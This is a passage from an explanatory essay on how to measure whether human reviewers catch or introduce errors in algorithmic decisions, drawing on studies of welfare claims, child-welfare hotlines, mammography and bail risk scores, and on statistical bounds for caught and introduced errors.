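Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Participants also adjusted these less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and by less when they did (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). A typical adjustment, even in the right direction, would have left most of a large error in place.

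Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail as an emergency brake. I think the result is narrower, because participants had only the profile that the model had used. The model's largest errors are likely to be for students whose scores were far from what their profiles suggested, such as a brilliant mathematician with an unpromising profile, and participants saw nothing on the screen that would identify these students. The experiment is good evidence that people can't catch errors when they have no more information than the algorithm.

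Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, by contrast, made the error easy to see. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with a recommended mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Either four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the recommendation was too harsh, or only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the recommendation was too lenient. The researchers also randomized whether teachers were told the mark came from a colleague or from an AI. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

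If all the teachers had left the mark at 5, the average distance would have been 3 points. With the harsh mark, the average distance was about 1.4 points under the colleague label and 1.6 under the AI label. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. With the lenient mark, the distances were about 1.9 for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

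These averages don't give capture rates, because an average distance of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers fully corrected the mark and half left it alone, or that they all moved it halfway. Randomizing the labels isolates the effect of a mark's source on the correction, and that effect is modest. I find it more striking that so much of the error remained under both labels when the checklist practically gave teachers the correct mark, though some may have disagreed that each correct answer was worth two points.

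A technical fault made possible an older study of the Allegheny County tool that Green cites. From August 2016, the county's child-welfare hotline used an algorithm that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk. If the predicted risk that a child would end up in care was high enough, the software marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. The fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into some of the calculations. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen, using data on 11,802 referrals.

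Of all the calls marked mandatory, staff sent 66% for investigation. They sent only 57% of those that the fault had wrongly marked, so they overrode 43% of the false flags. They did even better with scores that were too low. Among calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, and around 30% of the others.

This is encouraging evidence from trained people making real decisions, but the reference answer is only the score the algorithm would have given without the fault, not the truth about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly address this by looking at what investigators found. In the same band of scores, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls they looked into and for 15% of the others. But investigators visited only families whose calls staff had passed on, so the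 calls staff dismissed went unchecked. The recalculated scores are also imperfect, because information about a case, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, sometimes changed after the call.

The fault was also relatively easy for staff to catch, because they could open the county's records and see the correct history that the software had failed to load, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. They may not have noticed that the score was wrong, and may just have formed their own view from the call and the records. Others also helped to stop false alarms. A supervisor had to approve the dismissal of a mandatory call, and a social worker who visited the family could still decide not to open a case. A false flag that got past the hotline might therefore have led only to an unnecessary visit.

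### Do planted errors predict natural ones?

An agency could plant known errors among its claims and count how many its caseworkers catch. Software engineers have tried this since the 1970s to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. If testers find 80% of the planted bugs, they have probably found about 80% of the natural ones too, provided the two kinds are equally hard to find. Suppose the agency plants 200 errors and caseworkers catch 160, or 80%. They also catch 500 natural errors, so the agency estimates that there were 500 / 0.8 = 625 natural errors and that caseworkers missed 125. In the running example they missed 500, and the estimate is too low because the planted errors were easier to catch than the natural ones.

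Aurigemma and Panko (2010) say in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that people who plant errors tend to choose ones that are simple to define, and may not think of some kinds that occur naturally. To see how much this matters, the researchers used spreadsheets that business students had built for a class exercise, which contained 97 natural errors. Other students, who each checked one spreadsheet, found 56% of these errors. This is in line with earlier studies, in which people found 50% to 80% of planted errors.

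Two error-checking programs did far worse. Five people ran both on the same spreadsheets, and in 970 chances to flag an error, the programs produced only five useful flags. In an earlier test, four tools detected between 27% and 84% of 17 planted errors, but the comparison is rough because the tools were mostly different and Aurigemma and Panko tested only the flagging functions. They offer a plausible explanation for the low count. In 84% of the natural errors, the student had the wrong plan before typing anything, and such a mistake may leave nothing in the cell for software to detect. People also found these errors harder, catching 48% of them compared with 69% of the slips made while typing.

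The rate also depends on how large the planted errors are. Dong and colleagues replaced some of their AI's video scores with wrong ones and asked the 12 experts how far they agreed with each score. The experts flagged 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three, and 55% of those off by four. Overall they flagged 44% of the 26 planted errors, and 10% of the scores that were roughly right. Beforehand, the researchers had dropped any planted error that experts couldn't verify from the video itself. This makes for a fair test of attention, but natural errors don't pass through such a filter. (The experts were also only rating their agreement, so a flag is not the same as a corrected decision.)

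Research on AI systems that review scientific papers has the same difficulty. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system detected planted errors more often as the errors went from subtle to blatant. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The same systems would have scored higher on a test without omissions. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how his mix of errors compares with the mix in real papers.

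People may behave differently in a test even when the planted errors are perfectly realistic. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session and missed 12% of the same cancers. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference to the rarity of cancer in the clinic, where about 1% of mammograms showed it, compared with half in the laboratory. People who rarely find something become quicker to conclude that it isn't there. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a test, which may explain part of the difference.

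A test can err in the other direction if it encourages too much trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones. Radiologists who had seen a real tool make mistakes from the start might have been more suspicious.

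The hospital mammogram study is the best model for an agency that wants to plant errors. It used real cancers, including some that radiologists had originally missed, and they appeared so rarely that no radiologist reported recognizing a planted case. The software revealed that a case was part of the study only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. An agency could similarly add a few old claims to the ordinary queue each week, using claims on which a panel has already found the algorithm's errors. This would test reviewers on errors the algorithm actually made, at close to their natural frequency, but only on the kinds the panel could recognize.

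## Why one trial result fits many counts of caught errors

Suppose the agency in the running example knows only the error rates in the two arms, 10% without review and 7% with it, because nobody saved the algorithm's outputs for the reviewed claims. It can still calculate net correction exactly, but it can't tell how many errors caseworkers caught, and a larger trial wouldn't help.

### Two error rates and net correction

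Reviewed claims fall into four groups, depending on whether the outcome would be right or wrong in each arm of the trial. If a reviewer catches an error, the outcome would be wrong under automation but right under review. If the reviewer introduces an error, the outcome would be right under automation but wrong under review. The outcome would be wrong in both arms if the reviewer misses an error, and right in both for the remaining claims.

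In the automated-only arm nobody catches anything, so its wrong decisions are the claims of the "caught" and "missed" kinds. The wrong decisions in the review arm are the introduced and missed errors. As shares of all claims:

caught + missed = 10%

introduced + missed = 7%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

caught − introduced = 3%

Errors that reviewers miss are present in both arms, so they cancel when we compare the arms' error rates. When the outcome is whether the decision was right, the reduction in the error rate therefore equals the net correction. This relies on the assumptions that make the trial valid, and on the algorithm producing the same output for a claim in either arm. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the same identity for any yes-or-no outcome: the average effect is the share of people a treatment helps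 minus the share it harms.

*SIRIS* (2026) provides a real example, although its reviewers were AI models. Each model decided whether to keep a recommendation that came from a faulty simulation, then reviewed its own choice. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for a net gain of two. Someone who saw only Terra's scores before and after the review might conclude that it had changed very few choices.

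### How far the counts can vary

The four shares must also add up to 100%, which gives three equations for four unknowns, as Wu and colleagues point out. If we pick a value for the share of missed errors, the equations determine the other three shares, and any value from 0% to 7% satisfies all three equations.

| | Missed | Caught | Introduced | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No introduced errors | 7% | 3% | 0% | 30% |
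| The running example | 5% | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| No missed errors | 0% | 10% | 7% | 100% |

The trial would produce the same two error rates in all three rows. Caught errors could range from 3% to 10% of claims, and introduced errors from 0% to 7%.

These limits are an instance of the *Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds*, which say how often two events can coincide when we know only how often each one happens. For any events A and B,

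max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper limit holds because the overlap can't be more probable than either event. The lower limit holds because P(A or B), which equals P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), can't exceed 1, so P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. If A is "wrong if automated" and B is "wrong if reviewed", the overlap is the missed errors. With error rates of 10% and 7%, the lower limit is max(0, 0.10 + 0.07 − 1) = 0 and the upper limit is 7%. If the error rates were 70% and 60%, caseworkers would have to be missing errors on at least 30% of claims, but error rates are usually low enough that the lower limit is zero.

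The bottom row of the table is hard to believe because the caseworkers would have to fix all 1,000 of the algorithm's errors while spoiling 700 decisions that it got right. Wu and colleagues note that, in general, the bounds are attainable only in extreme cases. They suggest assuming that the two potential outcomes are positively correlated, which is reasonable here because a confusing claim is likely to mislead both the algorithm and the caseworker. If so, at least 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.7% of claims are missed errors, and caught errors are at most 9.3% of claims, only slightly below the 10% maximum without the assumption.

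If the agency could justify the stronger assumption that the correlation is between 0.4 and 0.7, the range for caught errors would shrink to between 3.9% and 6.2%. But it's hard to see where the agency would get those correlation limits except from records that already show which errors caseworkers caught.

*Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) describes an assumption that gives a single answer. Outcomes are *comonotonic* if a case that would do better than another in one arm never does worse than it in the other arm. When each decision is either right or wrong, this means review cannot both catch some errors and introduce others. Review lowered the error rate, so under this assumption it introduced none, which is the top row of the table. The opposite assumption, countercomonotonicity, gives the bottom row, and the trial data fit both assumptions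 equally well.

### Kallus on who a change harms

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the share of people who would do well under the existing arrangement but badly under a proposed change. In a trial of human review where the outcome is whether the decision is right, this is the share of introduced errors. He proves that even a perfect experiment can't identify this share unless, in practically every group defined by the recorded characteristics, everyone would get the same outcome in at least one arm. For example, if reviewed decisions were never wrong, there could be no introduced errors, and every algorithmic error would be caught.

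His simplest example has four equally common kinds of people: those who do well with or without the change, those who do badly with or without it, those it helps and those it harms. Half the people in each arm do well, so the average effect is zero, even though the change harms a quarter of all the people. The same result would also fit a change that affected nobody, or one that helped half the people and harmed the other half. Likewise, if both arms of a review trial had an error rate of 10%, the caseworkers might have changed nothing, or might have caught all 1,000 errors and introduced 1,000 others.

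Recorded characteristics, or *covariates*, can narrow the bounds. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 claims in each arm come from self-employed people. Among these claims, 700 final decisions are wrong in the automated-only arm and 300 in the review arm. Among the other 8,000 claims, the counts are 300 and 400. Caseworkers must therefore have caught at least 400 errors in the first group and introduced at least 100 in the second. The range for caught errors narrows from 300–1,000 to 400–1,000, and the range for introduced errors from 0–700 to 100–700.

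The upper limits stay the same, and would change only if the agency could find a group in which the two error rates add up to more than 100%. For the lower limits, two groups are enough to reach the tightest limit the covariates allow, according to *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025). Here, one group would be the claims on which review lowers the expected error rate, and the other would be the claims on which review raises it.

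Kallus tried this on a French job counselling experiment that measured whether people found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the share who did. The data were compatible with the switch harming nobody until the analysis included covariates, which put the lower limit on the share of people harmed above zero, even after allowing for chance. Some people must therefore have missed out on jobs they would otherwise have found, though the analysis couldn't show which people.

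He concludes that nobody can honestly call a change harmless just because its average effect is zero. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to choosing between options by counting the individuals harmed, because the counts can go round in circles. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest keep the latent infection.
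- Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with an extensively drug-resistant form.
- Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones also help at least as many patients as they harm. Yet compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds of patients. Sawant and Stensrud would instead give each outcome a value and compare the averages, which a trial identifies and which can't produce a circular ranking.

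The circle can arise only if outcomes have at least three grades. If every decision is either right or wrong, the number helped minus the number harmed is the difference between two processes' numbers of wrong decisions, and processes can always be ranked by that number. An agency choosing the process with the fewest wrong decisions can therefore ignore the separate counts of helped and harmed, but it needs them to know whether its caseworkers are good at spotting errors.

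### Groups defined by both results

Statisticians call groups like these *principal strata*, which are defined by what would happen to a case under both arms. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* names four in a trial where the outcome is survival: always-survivors, protected, harmed and never-survivors. In a trial of human review, these correspond, in that order, to right outputs left alone, caught errors, introduced errors and missed errors.

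Each arm shows only one of the two results for a claim, so each stratum is mixed with another. A wrong decision in the automated-only arm could belong to the caught or the missed stratum, and that arm doesn't show which. The gerontology paper separates some of its strata by assuming *monotonicity*, which there means that the treatment never causes a death. It describes this as plausible for telecare, which is meant to improve well-being. For human review, the same assumption would mean that caseworkers never spoil a right output. The agency in the running example would then report that caseworkers caught errors on 3% of claims, when the true figure is 5%.

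*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses strata to examine whether a risk score improves bail decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the score only if the case number ended in an even digit. In the first 1,891 cases, the score had little average effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrestees did afterwards. Imai and colleagues argue that the average effect on decisions doesn't show whether the decisions improved. With the score, the judge might detain the same number of people but choose them more wisely.

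The researchers therefore sort arrestees by what each would do if detained and if released. A "safe" arrestee wouldn't commit a new crime either way, a "preventable" one would do so only if released, and a "risky" one would do so either way. A helpful score should lead judges to detain more preventable arrestees and fewer safe ones. If detention never causes crime, and the score affects arrestees only through the judge's decision, the researchers can tell from the trial whether the score raised or lowered detention in each of these two groups. To estimate by how much, they also assume that the recorded facts include everything relevant that the judge knew. This assumption is doubtful, because the judge also read a police affidavit and sometimes heard about the arrestee's job and family, so they test how much the results depend on the assumption.

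### Saving the output

An agency that wants to count caught errors doesn't need to assume any of this if it saves the algorithm's output for each reviewed claim. In the automated-only arm, the output would have become the decision. To find out whether that decision would have been right, the agency compares the saved output with the reference answer. It already knows the decision the caseworker made. So it has both potential outcomes for every reviewed claim, and it can count all four strata without an automated-only arm. (Someone must be able to establish the right answer whichever decision the agency took.)

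Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024) use the same idea in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They consider trials that randomize whether a human decision-maker sees an AI's recommendation. The AI never acts alone in these trials, but the paper shows how to compare the AI acting alone with the human, with or without the AI's help.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment on court paperwork with a suitable design. Each participant checked 12 cases, drawn from a test set of 168, against a list of legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant's flags. The assistant can flag all 168 cases, so researchers can score it alone without a third group of participants. Anyone keeping such a log would need to account for the time limit, because after ten minutes the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, and the final decision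 might not be the reviewer's.

The method works because the missing potential outcome is a computer's output, which is easy to store. It's much harder to record what a person would have done without the computer. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study how often people who would have been right alone go wrong when a system restricts their options. To estimate this rate from people's unaided predictions, they have to assume monotonicity, which they call natural but unverifiable. A weaker assumption, which experiments can check, gives bounds on the rate.

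Some experiments record people's own answers first, as Dong and colleagues did with experts who rated teaching videos. The experts revised their ratings almost as often after seeing a sound AI score (17% of ratings) as after seeing a planted error (21%).

The trial and the log can also each provide data the other lacks. Suppose the panel can judge only the 700 overridden claims in the review arm. It finds 500 caught errors, or 5% of all claims in that arm, but can't tell how many errors caseworkers missed. A random sample of the automated-only arm shows that the algorithm is wrong on about 10% of claims. Dividing 5% by 10% gives a capture rate of about 50%, without anyone judging the claims that caseworkers didn't override.

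### Outcomes that no log contains

Suppose 20% of claimants fall into rent arrears in the automated-only arm and 19.8% in the review arm. In the earlier example, review produced this difference by keeping 120 claimants out of arrears and pushing 100 others in. But by the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, review could have kept anywhere from 20 to 2,000 claimants out and still produced the same two rates. A log of the algorithm's outputs wouldn't identify the true number, because a saved output doesn't show whether the claimant would have paid the rent, or what their health and income would have been, had that output been followed. Even when the caseworker agrees with the algorithm, the claimant's outcome may differ between the arms because review takes longer.

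Medical researchers have a partial remedy for a similar problem in comparing two diagnostic tests. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) explains that patients who get the same result from both tests get the same treatment whichever test is used, so only patients with conflicting results can be expected to have different outcomes. Researchers can therefore give everyone both tests and randomize only the patients whose results conflict. One such study, FOAM, planned to enrol 1,163 women with fertility problems and compare two ways of checking whether their fallopian tubes were open. *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2011) includes one example in which giving everyone both tests made a trial nearly four times more efficient.

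An agency could copy this by having caseworkers review every claim and, when they override the algorithm, using a lottery to choose which decision takes effect. Suppose 40% of the claimants in these overridden cases would fall into arrears under the algorithm's decision and 30% under the caseworker's. Since only 7% of claims are overridden, the effect averaged over all claims is 0.7 percentage points. An ordinary trial would need about 50,000 claims per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The lottery would need about 700 overridden claims in total, so caseworkers would have to review about 10,000 claims.

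The lottery measures a narrower effect than the pathway effect. Everyone in it waits for a caseworker, so the comparison leaves out the harm from delay. It still gives an average instead of a count of the people helped. Hot and colleagues also warn that clinicians who know that a patient's tests conflict may manage the patient differently. The agency would also have to let some decisions stand that its own staff thought were wrong, which may be hard to defend to those claimants.

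### How many claims each method needs

If the outcome is whether the decision was right, the log is also more precise than the trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 7% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs this many claims in each arm:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.03² ≈ 1,350

With the log, each reviewed claim scores +1 for a caught error, −1 for an introduced error and 0 otherwise, and the agency tests whether the average differs from zero. A formula that Connor published in 1987, which Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided* reproduces, gives the number of reviewed claims. It uses the share of claims that score +1 or −1, which is 7% here, and the difference of 3 points:

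[(1.96 × √0.07 + 0.84 × √(0.07 − 0.03²)) / 0.03]² ≈ 600

So the agency needs about 600 claims with reference answers instead of 2,700. The trial compares two different sets of claims, and one set may be harder by chance. The log lets the agency compare two decisions on the same claim, so a claim that is wrong both times adds nothing to the difference. With 10,000 reviewed claims, the standard error of the log's estimate would be 0.26 points, compared with 0.39 for a trial with 10,000 claims in each arm.

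Six hundred claims are enough to show that caseworkers do more good than harm, but too few to estimate the capture rate precisely. They would include only about 60 algorithmic errors, so an estimated capture rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

### When the trial and the log disagree

An agency that runs the trial and keeps the log has two estimates of the same quantity. The trial estimate is the error rate in the automated-only arm minus the final error rate in the review arm. The log estimate is the share of wrong outputs in the review arm minus that same final error rate. The estimates therefore differ only if their starting figures differ. With 10,000 claims in each arm, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 0.8 points. A larger gap needs another explanation, and here are some that could apply in the running example.

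| What happened | Trial's estimate | Log's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 3 points | 3 points |
| Claimants in the review arm filled in their forms more carefully | 4 points | 2 points |
| Caseworkers' corrections reached claims in the automated-only arm | 2 points | 3 points |
| The database overwrote the original output in half of the catches | 3 points | 0.5 points |
| The agency found errors in the automated-only arm only through appeals | −3 points | 3 points |

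In the second row, better forms reduce the algorithm's error rate in the review arm to 8%. Caseworkers catch half of those errors but introduce errors in 2% of all claims, leaving 6% wrong. Both estimates are sound, but only the trial's estimate includes the benefit of the better forms.

The third row is a case of interference. Suppose a caseworker reviewing one partner's claim corrects the couple's shared income record, and the algorithm then gets the other partner's claim right in the automated-only arm. If this reduces that arm's error rate to 9%, the trial understates how useful review is.

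The last two rows describe failures of record-keeping. The agency can find out which of these explanations applies by sending a random sample from both arms to the same panel and rerunning the algorithm on the forms as claimants originally submitted them.

Agreement between the estimates is reassuring about inputs and records, but it doesn't rule out problems that affect both estimates. For example, if a long queue makes caseworkers careless, the final error rate in the review arm rises and both estimates fall.

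### When the pathway effect is the caught-error rate

The 3 points would equal the share of claims on which caseworkers caught an error if four conditions held. An agency can check all four, some more easily than others.

- The outcome is whether the first decision was right, judged to the same standard in both arms. The agency can make sure of this when it designs the trial, by sending claims from both arms to one panel that doesn't know which arm they came from. With other outcomes the numbers can be far apart. In the German bank study, customers followed right advice more often when a banker was involved, although the bankers' net correction was zero.
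- The algorithm is wrong equally often in both arms. Comparing the saved outputs with the panel's answers tests this directly.
- Claims don't affect one another. A single trial can't fully test this, but the agency can check whether automated-only claims with a close link to a reviewed claim, such as a partner's, have fewer errors than similar claims without one.
- Caseworkers don't introduce errors. Trial data alone can disprove this, as in the example with the self-employed, if review raises the error rate in some group of claims. They can't confirm it, because catches may outnumber introduced errors in every group the agency thinks to examine.

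The last condition is the most likely to fail. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants introduced about twice as many errors as they caught. An agency can test the condition in its own process by having the panel judge a random sample of overrides, which is enough because a caseworker can introduce an error only by changing an output. In the running example, a sample of 100 overrides would contain about 29 introduced errors. If the panel found none, up to 3% of overrides might still be introduced errors, but that would be about 0.2% of all claims, and the caught-error rate would be at most about 3.2%.

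## When the right answer is seen only for some decisions

A panel of experts can often work out whether a benefit claim should have been paid, but it can't work out whether a court was right to jail someone before trial, because that depends on what the person would have done if free. The court learns only whether the people it releases commit new crimes. The decision therefore determines whether anyone observes the fact needed to judge it, which statisticians call the *selective labels* problem. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down.

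### Which counts go missing

Suppose the running example concerns bail. In each arm, the algorithm's output is "release" for 8,000 of the 10,000 arrestees and "detain" for 2,000. As before, it makes 1,000 errors, though real risk scores are wrong far more often. Of these, 600 are lenient errors, in which it releases someone who will offend, and 400 are harsh errors, in which it detains someone who would not have offended. In the review arm, judges catch 500 errors and introduce 200. Splitting the four-way table by output and decision gives these counts.

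| Output | Judge's decision | Would offend if free | Would not offend if free | What the court learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| release | release | missed error: 300 | right output left alone: 7,280 | both numbers |
| release | detain | caught error: 300 | introduced error: 120 | only the total, 420 |
| detain | release | introduced error: 80 | caught error: 200 | both numbers |
| detain | detain | right output left alone: 1,520 | missed error: 200 | only the total, 1,720 |

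The court can still count the 700 overrides, and it knows the outcomes for the 7,860 people whom judges released. But when a judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, the court can't tell whether the judge caught an error or introduced one. When the judge follows a recommendation to detain, the court can't tell whether the recommendation was correct or the judge missed an error.

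Counting only the visible cases doesn't help. The court would find 200 caught errors and 300 missed ones, and might report a capture rate of 40%. But the visible caught errors are all harsh and the visible missed ones are all lenient, so the 40% doesn't measure the capture rate for either kind.

### A total that random assignment equalizes

The court can calculate the difference between the two arms' error rates, even though it can't calculate either rate because each arm includes an unknown number of harsh errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove this for trials that randomize whether a judge sees an algorithm's advice, and the argument also applies to a trial of human review.

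Call an arrestee *harmless* if they would not offend when free. Every harmless arrestee is either released or detained, and detaining one is a harsh error. So in each arm,

harmless arrestees = harmless arrestees released + harsh errors

The court observes only the middle term. But random assignment makes the total on the left the same in both arms, apart from chance. Therefore,

harmless released (review) + harsh errors (review) = harmless released (automated) + harsh errors (automated)

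and rearranging gives

harsh errors (review) − harsh errors (automated) = harmless released (automated) − harmless released (review)

The court can count everything on the right-hand side. In the example, 7,400 people go free and stay out of trouble in the automated-only arm, compared with 7,280 + 200 = 7,480 in the review arm. Review therefore reduces harsh errors by 80. The court never learns that the actual numbers were 400 and 320. Lenient errors are visible in both arms, and review reduces them from 600 to 300 + 80 = 380, which is 220 fewer. Together that makes 300 fewer errors among 10,000 people, or 3 percentage points, just as a panel would have found if one could exist. (In the published paper, the line before the theorem has the sign of this step reversed. The theorem itself is correct.)

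A court may think that jailing a harmless person is worse than releasing someone who offends, or the other way round. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore give each harsh error a weight of ℓ and each lenient error a weight of 1. In the example, review changes the weighted total by −220 − 80ℓ, so it is better whatever the weight. If judges had reduced lenient errors only by detaining more people, including harmless ones, whether review was better would depend on ℓ.

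This method gives a less precise estimate because it uses the number of harmless people released, which is large and varies by chance, instead of the much smaller number of wrong decisions. With 10,000 people in each arm, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 0.8 points, compared with 0.4 if a panel could judge every case. The court would need about four times as many cases to get the same precision.

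### Recovering the caught errors

If the court also saves the algorithm's output for everyone in the review arm, it can work out how many errors reviewers caught. This derivation extends the argument of Ben-Michael and colleagues but is not one of their findings, and it depends on assumptions set out below.

Consider only the people for whom the output is "release". In the automated-only arm, all 8,000 go free and 600 of them offend. The lottery gives the review arm a similar 8,000, who should also include about 600 people who would offend if free. Judges release 7,580 of them, and 300 offend. The other 300 must be among the 420 whom judges detained. Judges therefore caught 300 lenient errors, and the remaining 120 detentions are harsh errors that they introduced. In general,

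lenient errors caught = offenders among "release" outputs (automated-only arm) − offenders among "release" outputs (review arm)

harsh errors introduced = "release" outputs that judges changed − lenient errors caught

If the arms have different numbers of "release" outputs, the court should compare rates and then scale them up. With groups of this size, each estimate has a margin of error of about 60.

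The court can count the other overrides directly. Judges released 280 people whom the algorithm would have detained. Of these, 200 did not offend, so judges caught 200 harsh errors, and 80 did, so judges introduced 80 lenient errors. Adding everything up gives 500 caught errors and 200 introduced ones, which match the true numbers.

The court can't tell how many harsh errors the judges missed. The automated-only arm detains everyone with a "detain" output, so the court can't observe how many of them were harmless. Of the 1,720 people whom both the algorithm and the judges wanted to detain, anywhere from none to all could have been harmless. The judges caught 500 errors and missed 300 lenient ones, so their capture rate could be anywhere from 500 / 2,520 ≈ 20% to 500 / 800 = 62.5%. A larger trial wouldn't narrow this range. Somebody would have to release some of those 1,720 people to see what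 happened. The court can calculate the capture rate for lenient errors alone, which is 300 / 600 = 50%.

Both this derivation and the one for the difference in error rates assume no interference. That assumption could fail if the jail is full and detaining one arrestee means releasing another. Recovering the caught errors also requires the algorithm to produce the same output for a person whichever arm they are in.

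Both derivations also assume that review affects offending only through the decision to release or detain, which is the hardest assumption to defend. Arrestees in a trial of human review know whether they stood in front of a judge, whereas those in a trial that randomizes whether the judge sees a score needn't know which group they are in. Suppose a stern warning from the judge stops 50 people from offending after their release. Only 250 of the people whom both the algorithm and the judge would release now offend, so the court calculates that judges caught 600 − 250 = 350 lenient errors and introduced 70 harsh ones. But 50 of those 350 are people whom the judge released, as the algorithm recommended, so the judge caught no error in their cases. The trial's comparison of crime rates would still correctly include the 50 prevented offences in the effect of review.

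### Dane County: showing judges a score

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to the Dane County bail trial that Imai and colleagues had analysed using principal strata. A judge decided every case in both arms. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to rate an arrestee's risk of missing court, committing a new crime, or committing a violent one. A formula combines these ratings with local policies to recommend either a signature bond, which releases the person on a promise to return, or cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. The analysis treats cash bail as detention, although some people pay it and go home.

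The data cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. Staff calculated the score for everyone, so the researchers could compare it with the decisions of judges who never saw it.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge had no score | Judge had the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Score recommended cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Score recommended signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
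| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

In Dane County, judges who didn't have the score disagreed with it in slightly over 30% of cases, and judges who had it disagreed in about 25%. Most of the agreement among judges who had the score would therefore have occurred without it. A court that always shows judges the score lacks this comparison, so the same rate of agreement there could be mistaken for deference. When judges and the score disagreed, the score was usually harsher.

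Seeing the score did not make judges' decisions significantly more accurate. Counts that Imai and colleagues published from an earlier version of the data illustrate the calculation. In 943 cases without the score, judges gave signature bonds to 211 people who went on to commit a new crime and 494 who did not. In 948 cases with the score, the numbers were 202 and 503. Lenient errors fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases, a drop of 1.1 percentage points. The share of cases in which a harmless person was released rose by 0.7 points, so harsh errors must have fallen by the same amount. The total error rate fell by 1.7 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of 5.5.

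Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated data, adjusted for the arrestees' characteristics, and described their estimates as relatively precise. A trial of this size could easily miss a 3-point improvement, at least on the raw counts. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the score recommended bail and those where it recommended release, and found no significant evidence that showing judges the score made their overrides more accurate.

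The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found similar results. The score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among arrestees who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But the share of all arrestees who committed a new crime before their case ended was 28% with the score and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score also had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

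Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations, that the score didn't distinguish well between risky and safe arrestees and that bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either. This matters for Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure of accuracy, which, as they acknowledge, considers only what a person would do on a signature bond. It counts cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if they would pay the bail and offend anyway. Judges could therefore become more accurate by this measure without preventing any crimes. If the 5% estimate is right, the selective labels problem is also milder than it looks, because most people behaved the same way after paying low cash bail as they would have on a signature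 bond.

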